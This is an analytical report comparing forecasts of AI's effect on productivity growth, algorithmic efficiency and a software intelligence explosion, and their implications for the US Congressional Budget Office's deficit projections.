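| AI affects 11% of tasks instead of 4.6% | 1.7% |
| AI saves 80% of the time instead of 27% | 5.0% |
| The formula uses the logarithm of the speed-up | 10.1% |
| The result is labour productivity instead of TFP | 17.7% |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 25. The time saved and the way the formula converts it into output together account for a factor of six, wider use for a factor of 2.4, and the switch to labour productivity for a factor of about 1.75.

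Using the logarithm raises the estimate because it implies that people do more of a task when it takes less time. Suppose an office can write a report in a fifth of the time. If it writes the same number of reports as before, it gains only the hours it saves. The logarithm implies that the office will spend as much time on reports as before, write five times as many and find the extra ones useful. Without that increase, saving 80% of the time on 11% of tasks would raise output per hour by about 10% instead of 18%.

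The last row changes what the forecast measures. Acemoglu multiplied the labour cost saving by labour's share because labour is only part of a task's cost. Output per hour rises by more than TFP in the long run because more productive firms also tend to invest in more equipment.

Anthropic's data from January 2026 imply even larger time savings. Adhikari reports speed-ups of 9 to 12 times, on tasks that account for 18–20% of wages. Acemoglu also started from about 20%, but he assumed that only 23% of those tasks would be worth doing with AI. Adhikari overlooks this assumption and concludes from the similar starting shares that almost the whole disagreement is about time savings. Anthropic made no such deduction, on the grounds that people who use Claude for a task have already decided it is worthwhile. Dropping the deduction would raise Acemoglu's forecast from 0.7% to 3.1%, while raising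 his time saving to 90%, a tenfold speed-up, would raise it only to 2.4%.

The large time savings are also the least reliable input. Anthropic got them by asking Claude to estimate how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user spent with it, and they cover only the tasks that people chose to bring to Claude. Anthropic also counted only tasks that appeared in the data at least 200 times. Adhikari calculates that including the rarer ones would have raised the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 5.

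Anthropic itself lowers the 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 1.2 after adjusting for tasks Claude fails at and for work that has to wait for something else. A lawyer who drafts a contract twice as fast, for instance, may still have to wait a week for the client's comments.

### What the formula leaves out

The task formula counts only savings on work that people already do. If AI helps a chemist find a drug that nobody would otherwise have found, there was no earlier cost to reduce. The formula therefore underestimates AI's impact wherever AI leads to new tasks or products.

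Bontadini and colleagues argue that the most important omission is AI's effect on innovation. They divide the economy into a sector that produces commercial knowledge, such as software and designs, and one that uses it. If the knowledge sector makes up 10% of the economy and AI raises its productivity growth by 5 percentage points a year, this adds 0.5 points to annual national growth for as long as the improvement continues, and more once other firms use the new knowledge. Their central estimate is that AI could add as much as 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 points in Europe.

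They also expect AI to have an effect sooner than earlier technologies did, because the industry behind it is already large. Software production is about 4% of GDP in some economies. Steam-engine production reached that share only in the 1860s, about 100 years after people first used steam power.

Their evidence that AI has already raised productivity is weaker. They calculate that producing and using software accounted for half of US labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024, and for half of its acceleration since 2012–17. They treat this as a sign of AI because programmers now create some software by machine learning instead of writing every rule by hand. But the total also includes payroll systems, booking websites and other software that runs on hand-written rules, so their approach could credit AI with much of the gain from digitisation.

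The strongest objection to Acemoglu's forecast is that its inputs are old. The experiments behind its estimate that AI saves 27% of labour costs took place before 2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since. Because the forecast multiplies its inputs together, doubling two of them would quadruple it. It would rise to 2.8% if AI became worth using for 46% of the exposed tasks instead of 23%, and saved 54% of labour costs instead of 27%. However, a more capable model doesn't always save time, as METR found with developers in early 2025. Adhikari argues that a large randomised study of current models, covering the full range of tasks people use them for, would do most to settle the question.

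### How much better algorithms improved training

Developers have improved language models partly by training them with more computing power and partly by finding training methods that need less of it. To predict what AI would be able to do if computing power stopped growing, forecasters have to know how much of the past improvement came from each.

In 2024 Ho and colleagues analysed 231 language models and estimated that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By that estimate, a developer in 2023 could match a model trained with 2012 methods using 1/22,000 of the computation.

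Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this with ablation experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small, modern language model and replaced its improvements, including the method that adjusts the model during training and the way it tracks word order, with older versions one at a time. Each time, they measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same performance. Individually, most of the improvements reduced the computation by less than half.

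The researchers also tested the improvements in combination, including the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Some improvements evidently solve the same problem, so the second adds less than it would alone. A forecaster who multiplied the published gain for each invention would credit algorithms with nearly three times the measured gain.

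Gundlach and colleagues did not test everything. From other studies, they took gains of about 2 for models that use only some of their parts for each word, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total at small scale was then

*7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 = 76,*

which is about 290 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

### Gains that grow with the computing budget

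Most of the missing improvement may come from methods that help more when developers use more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage.

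The other important change was in how developers divided a larger computing budget. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model and less on additional training data. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase both equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction had little effect on small models but made training 3.7 times more efficient at 2023 budgets. Including another 2.6-fold gain that didn't depend on scale, the improvements they could account for came to

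*352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360.*

On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the corrected budgets make up 88% of this total. Better data and many small improvements might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap to the estimate of 22,000.

Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one at today's computing budget, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in the budget. If a company's budget grows tenfold each year, its measured efficiency relative to the old method will double each year, even if its researchers invent nothing else. A forecaster might mistake this for a steady flow of inventions and predict a 32-fold improvement over the next five years, but the improvement would stop if the budget stopped growing.

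The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of modern Transformers that share one design but have growing training budgets. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against simpler Transformers, because they are twice as efficient as those at every budget.

This greatly affects a forecast in which computing power stops growing, whether because of regulation or a shortage of chips or electricity. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months. If that continued for five years at a fixed budget, training would become about 140 times more efficient. The 2.6-fold gain that doesn't depend on scale works out at only 9% a year, or about 1.5-fold over five years.

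The true figure could be well above 1.5. A company with a large but fixed budget might invent another method as important as the Transformer and get the full benefit immediately. But Gundlach and colleagues note that such a method can look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers with limited computing power might not recognise it.

### The limits of small experiments

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Leading models in 2023 were thousands of times larger, so the 352-fold estimate relies on a long extrapolation. If the Transformer's advantage grew in proportion to the computing budget raised to the power 0.40, a million times more computation would increase the advantage 251-fold. If the power were 0.35, the increase would be 126-fold, half as much.

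Better tuning of the LSTM could also shrink its gap with the Transformer. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have put far less effort into large LSTMs. Some of the Transformer's apparent design advantage may therefore come from better tuning, just as a learned solver can look better than it is when compared with a weak baseline.

The study covers methods introduced up to 2023 and measures only the efficiency of initial training. It leaves out reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues say another study estimated the benefit of these models as equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, though they cost more to run. The evidence is strongest for the modest gains at small scale, which the researchers measured directly, and weaker for the exact size of the gains at large scale.

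### A model of an intelligence explosion

These estimates feed into forecasts of whether AI research could start to accelerate itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion has two requirements. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or human researchers will hold up the rest of the work. It also has to become cheaper to run, because a fixed number of chips can support more AI researchers only if each one needs less computation. The second requirement is that

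*efficiency returns = growth in AI's efficiency ÷ growth in research effort*

must be greater than 1. Each doubling of research effort then makes AI more than twice as efficient, which provides more than enough AI labour for the next doubling.

Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. For efficiency, he averages four estimates, giving half the weight to the 3.2-fold yearly improvement that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues inferred from falling prices and a sixth to each of the others. The table shows the returns each estimate would give on its own. The calculation divides the logarithms of the yearly growth factors.

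| Source of the efficiency estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Falling prices of open-weight models | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training of language models (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training of image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |

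Misidentifying why AI prices fell could therefore change the model's conclusion. In the earlier example of hosts cutting their profit margins, the efficiency gain was 2.1-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. With that figure, Tadepalli's average would give returns of about 0.82, too low for an explosion.

The weight Tadepalli gives to the last training estimate is also debatable. The model holds computing power fixed, which is a reason to rely more on gains that don't depend on its growth. But the estimate covers the cost of training AI models, while the model uses the cost of running them. Tadepalli therefore chose the price-based estimate as his main one, though he acknowledges that it covers a short period and few AI models.

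The other requirement also depends on an attribution. METR measures the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, and that length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. His estimate for this requirement is 3.45, again with 1 as the threshold. Even if software's share were only 31%, the estimate would be about 2.3, still above the threshold.

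Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs, including 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and none of the fifth with the slowest. He warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate. The model also leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which could slow progress no matter how many AI researchers there are.

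He suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should concentrate on efficiency, because reducing its returns by only about 6% would bring them below the threshold. That advice depends on the returns being as close to the threshold as he estimates. If they were 0.8, no limit would be needed, and if they were 2, the government would have to halve them.

### AI in the US budget forecast

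The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes a ten-year forecast of the US economy and federal budget. In its February 2026 outlook, CBO expects "faster productivity growth as generative artificial intelligence (AI) is more widely adopted". CSIS says this was the first time the office added such an adjustment to its baseline, although CBO (2026) had already mentioned the effect in a shorter January forecast.

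The adjustment is small, at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Fortune (2026) reports that this would make output in 2036 about 1% higher than it would have been without AI. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the whole economy will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027.

CBO also publishes rules of thumb for how changes in the economy would affect the budget. According to CSIS, the productivity rule is that if growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower than expected, total ten-year deficits rise by about $300 billion. In CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, the four scenarios for 2027–2036 add between $166 billion and $379 billion to total deficits of $24.4 trillion. CBO (2024) describes the rules as roughly symmetrical, so faster growth would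 reduce deficits by about as much.

Suppose the forecast includes 0.1 percentage points of annual growth from AI, but AI adds nothing. GDP would be 0.1% below the forecast after one year, 0.2% after two, and 1% after ten. US GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, judging by CBO's figures for federal revenue. If it would otherwise grow by 4% a year, including inflation, the shortfall adds up to about $2.3 trillion over the decade. The federal government collects about 17.6% of GDP in revenue, so it would collect roughly $410 billion less than forecast. CBO's estimate is probably lower partly because slower productivity growth also tends to reduce interest rates, and therefore what the government pays on its debt.

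An error like this would be hard to notice in time. The lost revenue would be only about $6 billion in the first year, and more than half of the total would fall in the last three years. CBO estimates only a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%, a range 34 times as wide as the AI adjustment.

CSIS warns of a much larger error. It calculates that the government would have to borrow an extra $2.2 trillion over ten years if some of the recent rise in productivity came from employers shedding surplus workers and that part disappeared. By CBO's rule, this corresponds to about 0.7 points of growth a year. But the loss would be that large only if the budget forecast was based on all 0.7 points continuing. CBO's explicit allowance for AI is a seventh of that, so the cost of being wrong about AI alone would be closer to $300 billion.

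### Overestimating and underestimating AI

CBO could also have been too cautious. The table applies CBO's rule to other forecasts of AI's contribution to yearly growth. The results are rough because some forecasts are for TFP and others for labour productivity.

| Forecast | AI's contribution per year | Ten-year deficits compared with CBO's forecast |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI adds nothing | 0 | $0.3 trillion higher |
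| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | $0.1 trillion higher |
| CBO | 0.1 points | – |
| OECD economists | 0.18 points | $0.2 trillion lower |
| Anthropic, after adjustments | 0.7 to 1.2 points | $1.8 to $3.3 trillion lower |
| Bontadini and colleagues | up to 1 point | up to $2.7 trillion lower |

The larger figures require extrapolating the rule a long way. CBO says even its own workbook for applying the rules only approximates the results of its full models. One comparison suggests that simple multiplication can be far off. The White House expects growth of 3.0% a year, 1.2 points more than CBO. Under the rule, that difference would reduce deficits by $3.6 trillion, but American Action Forum, another think tank, reports that it accounts for $7.8 trillion of revenue. Deficit and revenue effects aren't strictly comparable.

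The rule also assumes that output gained from AI yields as much tax as other output. If AI moved income from wages to company profits, which the United States generally taxes less, the government would gain less than the table implies.

Overestimating AI's effect on growth has different consequences from underestimating it by the same amount. A government that borrows in expectation of growth that doesn't happen still has to repay the debt with interest, and CBO already expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036. A government that expects too little growth can cut taxes or increase spending later, but by then it may have closed services it could have afforded, or done too little to help workers whose jobs AI was about to change.

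Optimism about AI can also hide the cost of other policies, if the expected gains from AI are counted as offsetting it. CBO now expects the US population to grow by 0.3% a year over the next decade, half the rate it forecast a year earlier, and Fortune reports that the Trump administration hopes new technology will make up for the smaller workforce. If AI raises output by 1% while lower immigration reduces it by 1%, total output doesn't change, but the immigration policy still costs the country 1% of output, because the country could have had the gain from AI without lowering immigration.

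### Proposals for better official data

CSIS argues that better statistics would protect cheaply against errors of this size. It supports the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would expand federal data collection on AI and require an annual report on how AI affects the labour force.

Coyle and Poquiz recommend that statistical agencies start by finding out which AI services companies buy, using tax records or payment data. AI suppliers could report what customers use the services for. Existing surveys are a poor substitute because the British survey that asks managers about AI runs only once every three years, and neither it nor a separate government survey asks how much firms spend. Coyle and Poquiz also suggest asking workers in labour force surveys which tasks they do, how long the tasks take and which technologies they use. Economists could then replace several guesses in the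 task formula with measurements.

The 2025 edition of the international rules for national accounts lists AI as a separate type of software and recommends recording data as an asset. These changes should eventually make it easier to separate AI from the payroll and booking systems that economists now count with it. But if an accounting package contains a small AI feature, a statistician will still have to decide how much of the package's price to count as AI.

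Another option is a satellite account, a set of tables that gathers everything related to one activity without changing the main national accounts. Many countries have one for tourism, which combines parts of the hotel, airline and restaurant industries. Coyle and Poquiz propose satellite accounts for AI's environmental footprint, because its data centres may use electricity and water in one country to serve customers in another. An economic version could group AI chips, data centres, software and subscriptions, and subtract imports, so analysts would no longer have to choose their own categories.

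Spending and usage data can't show what would have happened without AI, but they would improve comparisons between industries such as Luck's.

AI companies hold some of the most useful data. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has divided its own AI research and development into 378 types of task, recorded how much staff time each one takes and rated how far AI has automated it. The company has published only the overall shares, so outside researchers can't use the ratings to check forecasts of how quickly AI will automate the work.
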